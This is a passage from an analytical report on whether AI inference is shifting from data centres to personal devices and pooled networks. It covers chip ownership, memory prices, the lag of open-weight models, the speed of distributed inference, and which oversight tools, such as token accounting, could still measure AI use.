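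A model running on local hardware can match a frontier model's score but take longer to answer. Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens to complete the index. At the 10.8 tokens per second that Ollama measured for another 27B model on a DGX Spark, generating that many tokens one answer at a time would take about 105 days. With reasoning switched off, the model used 25 million tokens and scored 37, so owners who are willing to wait longer can get more capability from the same machine.

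Small models had improved again by August. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, one point less than two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). This score isn't directly comparable with April's 42 because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between, but one of the two larger models, GLM-5.2, can be used to estimate the gap to the frontier. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4 from March and nine points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. Qwen3.8-27B was therefore probably about ten points behind Fable 5 and five or six months behind the frontier of its day.

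That is the shortest recent lag for a model small enough to run on a gaming card, and it is based on a composite of mostly public tests, the kind on which open models look best. The top score has since risen from 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June to 174 for Fable 5.2 in November, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's index. Epoch revises old scores whenever it updates the index, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable, but the rise is nearly a year's worth at the previous rate of 14 points a year.

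How much work leaves the data centre depends on whether people's needs grow as frontier models improve. For summaries, translation or routine letters, a model may already be good enough that a better one adds little. In software and research, people usually give better models bigger jobs. However, a commenter on *How far behind are open models* who has both Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B sometimes chooses Qwen for programming, because having to supervise it closely keeps the human familiar with the code.

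### What could change the lag?

Technical changes could shorten the lag. Epoch counted only models whose weights fit entirely in the graphics card's memory. Software can keep part of a larger model in the computer's slower ordinary memory, and Epoch expects such trade-offs to reduce the lag modestly. High-bandwidth flash would help much more if someone builds a personal machine around it, because it would make room for models the size of Kimi K2.6.

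Edwards and Emberson point out that the leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for reasons of safety, competition or profit. These unreleased models may be well ahead of the public ones, so comparing only released models can understate how far the models that run on people's own hardware lag behind the frontier.

The greatest uncertainty is whether companies will keep publishing weights. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, nobody can run it at home, however small it is. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so their lag depends on how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. When the WeirdML team repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models, the results since July 2024 hardly changed.

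Some companies already publish the weights of their small models but only sell access to larger ones. Alibaba publishes its 27-billion-parameter models and Meta publishes the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, while Epoch's May data list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the companies' own paid interfaces. This makes commercial sense if margins on small models are thin, as they probably are. Companies could therefore keep releasing models that run on gaming cards even if they stopped releasing the largest open models. Artificial Analysis' November ranking of small models also includes Google and the Institute of Foundation Models, so the supply wouldn't end if any one company withdrew.

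If every developer stopped publishing model weights, the models people had already downloaded would keep working. Their lag behind the frontier would grow by a month every month, apart from any improvements outsiders made to the existing weights, which can be considerable. In January 2025, a team from Stanford and other institutions released s1-32B, which it had built on Qwen2.5 32B, and raised the model's GPQA-Diamond score from 47 to about 60.

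## Where does inference run today, and is it moving to devices?

Data centres bring in about 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue, a larger share than a year ago. People can also now buy laptops that run fairly capable models, and products that try a task on the device first and send only the hard steps to the cloud. Chip sales and ownership records show where the hardware is but not how many tokens each machine processes, so any figure for how much inference runs in each place is an estimate.

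### Who buys and owns the chips?

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, or 92.9 percent, from data centres. In the quarter to July, the share was 92.5 percent ($89.0 billion of $96.2 billion), according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026). In the October quarter a year earlier, it was about 90 percent, based on the $51.2 billion of data-centre revenue in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Nvidia calls the rest of its revenue, which includes gaming cards, "edge computing". That revenue rose 42 percent in a year to $8.2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), while data-centre revenue rose 110 percent.

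Revenue overstates data centres' share of computing capacity. An RTX 5090 gaming card has more than half the memory bandwidth of an H100 and costs about $2,000, while data-centre chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Nvidia's accounts also leave out the processors that Apple, Qualcomm and Intel put into phones and laptops.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every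 seven months since August 2024. All these figures cover only dedicated AI accelerators, so the 71 percent is a share of data-centre capacity and excludes laptops and phones.

Spending plans suggest the build-up will continue. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Of the October total, $203 billion falls in the financial year ending in January 2028. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the same five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

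AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to the same Epoch AI overview. If 70 million American computers each ran a model for an hour a day at 100 watts, they would draw about 0.3 gigawatts on average (70 million × 100 W ÷ 24).

### How much of that capacity does inference?

Data centres also train models, and no record of chip ownership separates training from inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. The large cloud companies divide their chips among outside customers, their own AI labs, and products such as advertising and content recommendation. Epoch AI says it is unclear which of the three uses the most.

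In 2025, OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between inference and research, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A year earlier, research took the larger share. Cameron McCaskill, head of sales at the chip company Positron, says inference now makes up two-thirds of AI workloads, up from 15 percent in 2023. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) quotes his figure without a source or a unit, and Positron sells inference servers. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the exact share, though it agrees with the shift toward inference at OpenAI.

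If data centres overall use half their capacity for inference, as OpenAI does, then about 10 million H100-equivalents were running inference at the end of 2025. There is no comparable count for personal devices, because programs like LM Studio download models to a PC and can then run them offline.

### What does the claim of 30 to 40 percent measure?

Although their use is hard to observe, their capacity can be estimated. Dunnmon and colleagues, who argue that idle American devices could add 30 to 40 percent to the country's inference capacity, compare peak arithmetic. They count 14 million data-centre chips at 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second each, and 70 million personal computers at 150 trillion each:

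(70 million × 150) ÷ (14 million × 2,000) = 37.5 percent

The number of data-centre chips looks about right. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, the total is 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which would put 14.4 million of them there. The 150 trillion figure is much rougher, because it is a single average for everything from thin laptops to gaming desktops.

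Memory bandwidth is a better measure of how fast a machine can generate text for one user. The table below uses the midpoints of Dunnmon and colleagues' device counts. The assumed bandwidth is 120 GB/s, Apple's figure for an M4 laptop, for all Macs and for PCs with a small built-in AI processor. For PCs with Nvidia RTX graphics it is 350 GB/s, because most gamers own cheaper cards than the 1,008 GB/s RTX 4090. For data centres, the starting point is Epoch AI's estimate of 70 million terabytes per second (TB/s) for all AI chips shipped since 2022. The United States is assumed to have 72 percent of that bandwidth, the same as its share of arithmetic.

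| United States | Number | Bandwidth of each | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macs with Apple chips | 40 million | 120 GB/s | 4.8 million TB/s |
| PCs with Nvidia RTX graphics | 22.5 million | 350 GB/s | 7.9 million TB/s |
| Other AI PCs | 12.5 million | 120 GB/s | 1.5 million TB/s |
| All these computers | 75 million | | 14.2 million TB/s |
| AI data centres | | | 50 million TB/s |

The computers have about 28 percent as much bandwidth as the data centres. Adding 100 million phones with the iPhone 17 Pro Max's 43 GB/s would raise this to 37 percent. Comparing bandwidth therefore leads to nearly the same result as comparing arithmetic capacity, and Dunnmon and colleagues' percentage is a fair estimate of peak capacity.

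Peak capacity is a poor guide to output, however, because data centres batch many users' requests and a laptop usually has only one user. If data centres serve 30 users at a time, computers with 28 percent of the bandwidth would generate about 1 percent as many tokens with the same model. With very long contexts, where batching may raise output no more than eightfold, they would generate about 4 percent as many. Both figures double if only half of the data-centre chips do inference. Both are for all 75 million computers running around the clock, and would be a twentieth as large if the computers ran 5 percent of the time.

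Devices compare better with data centres at reading prompts, because a long prompt fills a batch by itself. Going by PrismML's measured speeds, the 75 million computers would have about a quarter of the data centres' capacity for this work if they were all as fast as an Apple M4 Pro, but most are slower.

Dunnmon and colleagues also claim that using the devices would multiply the number of simple queries the country could answer by 2 to 4. They assume that simple queries go to gpt-oss-20b on people's computers and the rest go to Qwen3-235B in data centres. The small model uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and the large one uses 22 billion, so a simple query takes about a sixth as much computation on the small model. With a router that is right 80 percent of the time, they calculate that the country could answer 3.2 times as many queries.

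But data centres could run the small model too. If they ran it on their own chips for the same queries, they would answer about 2.5 times as many queries without laptops. With a perfect router they would answer 3.9 times as many, compared with 2.6 times in the version with devices. That version does worse because it sends all the easy queries to people's computers, which become the bottleneck. As with the savings in the Stanford study, most of the gain comes from using a smaller model.

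The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock in data centres grows at that rate, the number of AI-capable computers would have to rise from 70 million to 175 million within a year to keep the ratio at 37.5 percent, unless the new ones were faster. Dunnmon and colleagues estimate that the country has about 210 million PCs and Macs in total. Data-centre capacity for running agents has grown even faster, 4.6-fold in a year, according to an Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

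### What reached the market in 2026?

Personal machines are improving as well. Nvidia's DGX Spark went on sale in October 2025 at $3,999, according to Constellation Research, and now costs $4,699. The same chip has since gone into laptops sold under the name RTX Spark. Tom's Guide listed Dell, HP, Lenovo, Asus, MSI and Acer among the makers planning to ship them this autumn, and Microsoft is building one too. The laptops offer 128 GB of memory shared by the processor and graphics, and they run Windows and ordinary software, whereas the DGX Spark runs Linux.

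A Windows Central reviewer used one of these laptops, a Lenovo, as an everyday machine for about a week. Installing LM Studio, downloading the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 and sending a first prompt took about five minutes. The reviewer suggests that people with ordinary PCs choose a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and run it on a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory.

Apple's laptops have improved most at reading prompts, where they were weakest, as PrismML's tests of the M4 Pro and M5 Pro showed. The column in Hindustan Times cites a report that the largest model run on a phone so far had 4 billion parameters and ran on Apple's A20 Pro chip. PrismML has run a heavily compressed 27-billion-parameter model on an older iPhone, so the report may refer only to less compressed models. Apple may also be planning a server. Liu (2026), in *Apple, Xiaomi, Qualcomm each eye edge AI ecosystem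 gains*, cites market sources who say it would use two to four unreleased M8 Ultra chips and serve developers, large companies and government agencies. Apple has not commented.

Several new products divide the work between device and cloud. Perplexity's Portable Computer, which combines a local model with agent software on DGX Spark hardware, starts every task on the owner's machine. If the local model can't handle a step, the software asks the owner for permission to send that step to the cloud. The cloud provider's token bill would then include only that step.

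Apple's operating systems decide whether a request runs on the device or on Apple's own cloud servers, and a person rewriting an email may not think of it as using AI. Mitchell (2026) argues in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* that whoever controls the interface may control the routing. This gives a few companies considerable influence over how much inference leaves the data centre. A chip company such as Intel, as Mitchell points out, earns more if work stays on the PC, while a company that sells cloud subscriptions benefits if the work runs in the cloud.

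Sales of these machines don't show that people run models on them. Dunnmon and colleagues cite an industry estimate that AI-capable PCs made up 14 percent of worldwide PC shipments in the second quarter of 2024, but their essay also describes the AI chips in laptops as idle most of the day. Microsoft's Copilot app comes with Windows 11 but relies on the cloud for its answers, according to Windows Central. The PC's own AI processor handles smaller features such as Recall, which searches a record of what was on the screen. Someone who buys an AI PC and uses AI every day can therefore still send every question to a data centre.

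### Why does a memory shortage favour data centres?

Personal devices compete with data centres for memory. Data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM, the basic type of memory in phones and laptops. When manufacturers make more HBM, they have less capacity left for ordinary DRAM. AI chips used more than 90 percent of all HBM produced in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and demand exceeded supply, which pushed HBM prices up sharply in early 2026.

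Data centres have begun to use ordinary memory for inference too. Positron builds its servers around this memory because HBM is scarce and expensive, McCaskill told Knight. Oracle is starting up only about 340 of these servers this quarter, but Positron raised $875 million in September to build more, and each one uses memory that could have gone into PCs.

The big buyers are also reserving memory years ahead. Nvidia's purchase commitments rose by $111 billion in the latest quarter, and Tom's Hardware reports that multiyear memory agreements account for most of the increase. Nvidia would have less reason to sign such agreements if it expected memory to become plentiful soon, though they are not a price forecast. A laptop maker with less money to commit may have to buy what remains.

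Engadget found a 32 GB kit of PC memory for $434, or about $13.60 per gigabyte. At that price, enough memory to hold the 17.6 GB build of Qwen3.6-27B costs about $240, and enough to hold Kimi K2.6, which takes up around 600 GB, costs more than $8,000. A provider can pay several times as much per gigabyte as a laptop buyer and still spend less per user on memory for the weights, because a batch of users shares one copy.

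The DGX Spark's 128 GB of memory would cost about $1,740 at the same retail price, so higher memory prices may explain part of its price rise. But a shortage doesn't reduce the memory people already own, and it gives developers more reason to compress their models. PrismML's 5.9 GB model needs only about $80 worth of memory. Expensive memory should therefore slow the spread of machines that can hold large models more than it slows the use of small models.

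### Is the data centre a new mainframe?

In a column carried by Hindustan Times, Andy Kessler expects local AI to overcome these obstacles as earlier computers did. Mainframes lost ground to smaller, cheaper machines, and he thinks the same will happen in AI. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson told him that a new technology tends to replace an old one when it is ten times better or cheaper, and Kessler already sees several such gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic were charging $1 to $2 per million input tokens for some models, while comparable Chinese open-weight models cost 6 to 12 cents. PrismML's compression reduced a model's memory needs by a factor of 9 to 10.

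Kessler notes that if prices fall by 90 percent, usage has to grow tenfold to keep revenue level. He compares data-centre companies with Global Crossing, a heavily indebted telecoms company that failed because prices fell too fast, even though internet traffic was still growing. He expects cancelled projects and debt defaults at some point, perhaps after a peak in 2027, though he stresses that he can't predict the date. He thinks training and scientific research will stay in data centres, while chatbots and agents will increasingly run on PCs, phones and smart glasses.

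The history partly supports him. In the 1950s, the computer engineer Herbert Grosch proposed that a computer's power rises with the square of its price, so a machine that cost twice as much did four times the work. Under that rule, it made sense for an organisation to buy one large machine and share it. Mass-produced microprocessors ended that advantage by making calculations cheaper on a desktop computer than on a mainframe. Desktop owners also no longer had to wait for a central department to schedule their jobs. Slow and expensive connections were another reason to keep the computer nearby.

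From the 2000s on, much of this work moved back to central machines. Fast internet connections made a distant server almost as responsive as a local one. People wanted to reach the same files from a phone, a laptop and an office computer. Companies that had bought enough servers to handle their busiest hour could rent capacity instead, and the cloud provider could run other customers' work during the quiet hours.

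Most of the conditions that moved computing from central machines to personal devices don't hold for AI at present. Batching requests gives AI an economy of scale similar to Grosch's rule, which held that larger computers deliver more computing per dollar. Pooling customers works as well for AI as for other cloud services. The network is no obstacle for text, because even a long letter is only a few kilobytes.

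The tasks people used PCs for also differ from some AI tasks. Writing a letter or keeping a household budget didn't get much harder from one year to the next, so PCs caught up with those tasks and stayed ahead. Summaries and translations may be similar, but agent jobs have kept growing. Mainframes also didn't compete with PCs for most of the world's memory.

Local AI does have two advantages, privacy and the fact that many people already own a suitable machine. A company in 1981 had to buy PCs before it could stop using the mainframe, but someone with a recent MacBook only has to download a model. Apple's models come with the operating system, so they don't need a separate download.

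The best reply to Kessler is that the Chinese models he cites cost 6 to 12 cents per million tokens because hosting companies run them in data centres. Such prices could well take customers away from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they give those customers less reason to run a model at home, since doing so would save them at most 6 to 12 cents per million tokens. A tenfold price gap between two hosted services shows that the market for models is competitive, but it isn't evidence that inference is moving to devices.

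His claim about demand is also open to question. The growth rates that Borri and colleagues report for OpenRouter imply that its token volume grew about 22-fold in the year to September 2026, which would more than offset a 90 percent fall in price. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's tokens and was gaining customers quickly, so worldwide demand probably grew more slowly.

Even a financial crash might not send inference to devices. Global Crossing's cables stayed in service after its bankruptcy, and cheap network capacity later helped make cloud computing practical. If data-centre owners defaulted, new owners could buy their chips at a discount and charge even less per token. However, a crash would slow data-centre construction and might free memory for personal devices.

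Kessler may still be right about the number of requests. If Apple, Google and Microsoft let their operating systems answer routine questions on the device by default, most everyday requests could leave the data centre without users having to choose a model or compare prices. Data centres could lose all of those requests and still grow because of agent work.

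## Can inference spread across many operators?

A central count of AI use can become less complete even if every model stays on a server. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a company can run one for its own staff, and dozens of hosting companies can sell tokens from the same model. Strangers can also link their machines over the internet to run a model too large for any of their machines alone. The few large model providers have no record of the tokens generated in these ways. But most of the new operators need the same kinds of chips and can rent them from the same clouds, so the number of operators can grow much faster than the number of places where their use would have to be counted.

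### Companies that run their own models

A company that self-hosts on a rented server still gets a bill for chip-hours. If it keeps the server in its own building, the main traces are the chip purchase and the electricity bill. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips draws about 14 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in a large office's electricity use.

The five largest owners held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The other 29 percent is a rough ceiling on self-hosting with owned data-centre chips, and self-hosting firms share it with smaller cloud companies, governments and Chinese technology groups. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 10,000 firms with eight H100s each would own 0.4 percent of it. Owning a tenth would take 250,000 such firms. The ceiling excludes gaming cards, which are enough for a small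 firm to run a 27-billion-parameter model.

The share of firms that self-host is therefore a poor guide to how much computation providers no longer record, because a firm with one gaming card counts as much as a bank with a thousand data-centre chips. The number of firms matters more to an inspector looking for a forbidden model, because any of their servers could hold a copy.

### Dozens of companies selling the same model

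A firm can use an open-weight model without running its own server by buying tokens from a host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) studies the hosts listed by AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares hosts and routes requests to them. In the last quarter of 2025, AI Ping listed 29 providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. If one of the 23 closed or raised its prices, a customer could move to any of the other 22.

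Customers have good reasons to compare hosts. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, choosing among hosts cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 37.8 percent compared with buying directly from the official provider. The researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, and they didn't test whether the cheaper hosts' answers were equally good. According to *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), the same model can differ between hosts in quality, speed and availability as well as price, and these differences change over time.

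A long list of hosts doesn't show how traffic divides among them. QwQ-32B, for example, had a fair number of hosts on AI Ping but was little used. Demand also clustered on a few models. Among the 16 model families that Li and colleagues show, DeepSeek-V3/R1 received 32 percent of requests and the top five together received 87 percent. These are shares of requests by model family in one service's sample, not global shares or the market shares of hosts.

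Counting the tokens processed by 29 hosts would require 29 separate token bills, possibly from several countries. The bills may not measure the same thing, because a host can run a compressed version of a model under the original name. A routing service such as AI Ping partly restores the central record by logging the model, host and number of tokens for each request it routes. An auditor who added the router's records to the hosts' would count those tokens twice.

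The hardware behind the sellers is in fewer hands:

| What | Who holds it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3/R1 for sale on AI Ping, late 2025 | 23 hosts | Li and colleagues |
| Global cloud capacity | 3 companies, about 63% | Liberman and Liberman |
| AI computing capacity, end of 2025 | 5 companies, 71% | Epoch AI |
| Data-centre graphics chips | Nvidia, 85% | Liberman and Liberman |
| Contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips, 2020 | TSMC, about 90% | Sastry and colleagues |

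The cloud and Nvidia figures come from *We watched social media concentrate* (Liberman and Liberman, 2026), a commentary that gives no source for either. Liberman and Liberman founded Gonka, a pooled network they present as the alternative to concentrated computing, so they have an interest in high numbers. But Epoch AI's estimate supports the same conclusion. The cloud figure covers all computing, not just AI.

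One company can appear at several levels. Amazon owns chips, rents them out and sells Llama tokens through Bedrock. A host can also operate without Nvidia chips, as Groq does. Still, a handful of owners could report the chip-hours for most of the capacity, whereas counting tokens requires asking every seller.

### How strangers' machines share one model

Pooled networks go further, because they don't need data-centre chips. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. In a pooled network, each machine holds a group of consecutive layers and sends its output over the internet to the machine with the next group. The last machine's output determines the token, which has to return to the start before work on the next token can begin.

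The messages are small. In a system that Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, describe, each token of Llama 3.1 8B sends 16 KB from one machine to the next. A line that carries 100 megabits per second (Mbps) needs only 1.3 milliseconds for that, but the delay between two distant machines is often tens of milliseconds. For a single user, the speed is roughly

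tokens per second = k ÷ (N × d + c)

where N is the number of machines, d the delay from each to the next, c the total computing time for one pass through the model, and k the number of tokens that the pass yields. The formula adapts one from Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, who leave out the trip back to the first machine.

With eight machines and 30 milliseconds between each, the delays add up to 240 milliseconds per pass. Even with infinitely fast chips, the chain could generate only about four tokens per second. Speculative decoding raises this limit by letting the chain check several drafted tokens in one pass. If each pass confirms five tokens, the limit rises to about 20 per second.

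Real chips add computing time. Suppose each machine is a gaming card that holds 20 GB of a dense model and reads it at 1,008 GB/s. Each card then needs about 20 milliseconds per pass, so all eight need about 160 milliseconds, and the speeds fall to 2.5 and 12.5 tokens per second. Adding machines makes room for a larger model but doesn't speed up computing for a single user, because each machine must wait for the one before it.

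Five confirmed tokens per pass is also a little optimistic. Song and colleagues got about three to four with Qwen3-8B, using a method that checks some tokens less strictly than usual. At 3.5 tokens per pass, the eight machines could generate at most 15 tokens per second, not counting computing time.

Every extra machine in the chain adds a delay, so it makes sense to use as few as possible. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes scheduling software that does this and keeps each chain within one region. Any machines left over run more copies of the model, which lets the network serve more users but doesn't speed up individual answers.

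### How fast are pooled networks in practice?

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, of the same name, that ran BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters that takes 352 GB at 16 bits. On 14 servers in Europe and North America, it generated 0.83 tokens per second. In a test with 12 simulated servers, cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 Mbps did not change the speed for short sequences. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds cut the speed from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second.

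Newer systems are faster, though mostly with smaller models:

| Model | Machines | Network | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B (2022) | 14 servers | Internet, two continents | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2026) | 4 Intel PCs | Relay server | 1.74, or 5.42 with ten drafted tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | 2 Intel laptops | Same Wi-Fi | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | 2 Intel laptops | Same Wi-Fi with 100 ms of delay added per hop | 2.8 |
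| LLaMA 30B (2026) | 3 gaming cards | Simulated 20 Mbps links | 67 in total for 32 requests |

The three Llama 3.1 rows come from Berenbaum and Venkatachalam, who work for a start-up and for Intel. Their 70B test ran on Intel's own cloud, so it shows what one company can do with its own PCs, not what unrelated operators can do together. The system produced 5.42 tokens per second, which is just about fast enough for a slow reader. Both delay and the time needed to read the model limited its speed. The model's files total about 36 GB, and such PCs can read roughly 136 GB/s, so reading the files takes at least 0.26 of the 0.57 seconds that each token needs without drafting.

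Splitting a model across machines helps mainly when it's too large for one. In the same paper's headline result, two laptops sharing the 8B model served two users at 44 tokens per second in total, 1.79 times the speed of one machine with one user. But the model fits on a single laptop. If each laptop had run its own copy at 24.5 tokens per second, the speed of the faster one alone, the total would have been 49 without a network.

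The last row comes from Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. They focus on work that can wait, such as processing many documents overnight, so they try to raise total throughput and accept about two tokens per second for each request. They also ran Petals on three gaming cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Sending data between the cards took 57 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent inside a data centre.

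Drafting can slow generation when many requests share a slow line. For 32 requests, Chen and colleagues send 416 KB from one machine to the next at each step, which takes about 0.17 seconds at 20 Mbps. If every request carries ten candidate tokens, the transfer takes 1.7 seconds. If only four of the ten are accepted, each one requires two and a half times as much data transfer as a token generated without drafting. Their software therefore switches drafting off when the line is too slow.

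Better scheduling recovers some of the lost time. In November, *PipeAxes* (2026) reported on a model split between two sites connected by a 250 Mbps link. With standard serving software, the chips spent 80 to 89 percent of their time waiting. The paper's scheduling method cut this to about 40 percent.

Idle hardware makes tokens expensive. Chen and colleagues price each gaming card at $0.56 per hour, so at 67 tokens per second their setup costs about $7 per million tokens. Erdil put an efficient data centre's cost at $0.27 per million for a model more than twice as large. If volunteers charged only for their electricity, at 575 watts per card and the American household rate, the pool would still cost about $1.30 per million. The 67 tokens per second were measured at 20 Mbps, the slowest connection tested, so a faster connection would narrow the gap.

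Long prompts are a further obstacle because bandwidth limits how quickly they can move between machines. In Llama 3 70B, each token travels between machines as 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB at two bytes each. A prompt of 92,000 tokens, the median context in the DeepSWE agent tests, comes to 1.5 GB and takes two minutes to cross a 100 Mbps link. The machines can send it in pieces so that all the links carry data at once, but the answer still can't start in less than two minutes. Compressing the numbers to half their size, as Petals does, would still leave a one-minute wait. Pooled networks are therefore worst at agent work, which accounts for most of the tokens on OpenRouter.

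### Can anyone trust a pool of strangers?

A user of a pooled network can't easily tell whether every machine did its share of the calculation. A machine's owner could save computing power by returning made-up numbers or running a simplified version of the layers. If owners cheat on 1 percent of machines and the software picks eight machines at random for each chain, about 8 percent of chains will include at least one of those machines.

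Borzunov and colleagues suggest that each server deposit something of value and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the inputs can repeat the calculation and claim the deposit if the result is wrong. A server that cheats therefore risks losing its deposit, but some false outputs would still get through. Repeating every calculation would double the work, and different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest result may not match exactly.

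A public pool offers less privacy than an ordinary host. Borzunov and colleagues say that the machines holding a model's first layers can work out the user's text from the numbers they receive, and advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private network. A law firm that avoids the cloud to protect its files would therefore gain nothing from a public pool, where strangers could read them.

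Machines also leave without notice. BLOOM needs 22 graphics cards with 8 GB of memory each at 8 bits, or 44 at 16 bits. If each machine in the chain has one card and a 99 percent chance of staying for a whole session, the chance that all of them stay is 80 percent with 22 machines and 64 percent with 44. When a machine leaves, its part of the key-value cache is lost. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of what it sent to each server and resends it to the replacement, which rebuilds the cache. In a long agent session, that could mean resending 1.5 GB.

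A pooled network needs a lot of record-keeping to cope with all this. In Tong and colleagues' system, every machine reports its speed and delays to a shared directory every one or two seconds. Payment adds more records. Petals let people use the network without contributing a machine. Borzunov and colleagues saw that this could leave too few servers, so they proposed rewarding contributors with points.

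*An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller version. It is a work in progress that expired as an internet draft in September. Each participant registers an identity, puts down a deposit and signs a commitment before doing a piece of work. The network then pays rewards, imposes penalties and updates reputations. Anyone who could read the records of these steps could estimate how much inference each participant had done. A paid pool of strangers may therefore leave a better record of its use than a company running its own server.

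The record might not show who the participants are, because they create their own identities and can hold several. A group of friends or colleagues who trust one another needs no payments or public ledger, so it could run a large open-weight model with hardly any outside record if its members could tolerate speeds of a few tokens per second.

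## What could still be measured if much inference ran locally?

No current meter counts what people run on their own laptops and phones, and no proposed meter is close to doing so. Existing meters would still work for data centres, but each would miss something different. If routine requests moved to devices, token records would lose most of their entries but a smaller share of their tokens, while electricity readings and chip registers would hardly change.

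### Token records stay accurate but cover less

Model providers already count tokens for billing. In May 2026, Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock and found that all four report token counts for each request. Anthropic's record separates new input, input stored in the cache, input read from the cache, output, and reasoning. A regulator could ask for totals in these categories without waiting for new technology.

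Any request that moves to a laptop or a company's own server no longer appears in these records. On OpenRouter, moving everything except coding and agent tasks to devices would remove about three-quarters of requests and one-third of tokens. Self-hosting could remove more, because a company with good servers can run agents on them too. The remaining records would be as accurate as before but harder to interpret. If a provider's total fell by a tenth, a regulator couldn't tell whether people were using AI less or had started running it on their own hardware.

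A monthly total from each provider would cost little to collect and reveal almost nothing about individuals. Records of single requests are much more sensitive. Ansari considers monitoring at that level legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unclear whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would allow monitoring detailed enough to enforce rules.

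Regulators would also have to trust the companies' own numbers. One possible check is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer's hardware that can sign a statement saying which code it ran. Ansari estimates that this is two to three years away for inference, because the technology exists but none of the four companies offers it through its model service.

### Fifteen of twenty tools exist, for providers

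Ansari rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference, including token accounting. Six of them monitor use, seven verify that reports are true, and seven enforce limits, for example by filtering a model's output or capping a customer's requests.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Token accounting |
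| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Signed statements from sealed hardware |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote an answer |
| Speculative | No working basis yet | 1 | Energy accounting for each request |

Only four of the fifteen deployable mechanisms monitor use. They track total tokens, reasoning and cached tokens, the region that handled a request, and the account that sent it. The other eleven verify or enforce, so the total of fifteen overstates how much a regulator could measure.

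Ansari assigned all the ratings, and a second person independently re-rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms. They agreed on five. The second rater was one step stricter on the other two, signed records of agents' tool calls and inspection of models' written reasoning. Using those stricter ratings would reduce the fifteen to thirteen. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. Ansari acknowledges that seven is a small sample.

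The ratings also rest entirely on evidence from commercial providers. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a limit on coverage and doesn't rate them separately, so a mechanism rated "currently deployable" can be useless on a laptop. Ansari finds no shared basis for monitoring a model that runs on its owner's machine without a connection to any provider. For overseeing a government that runs models on its own infrastructure, Ansari rates seventeen of the mechanisms inadequate, three partly effective and none adequate.

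### What cloud companies know about their customers

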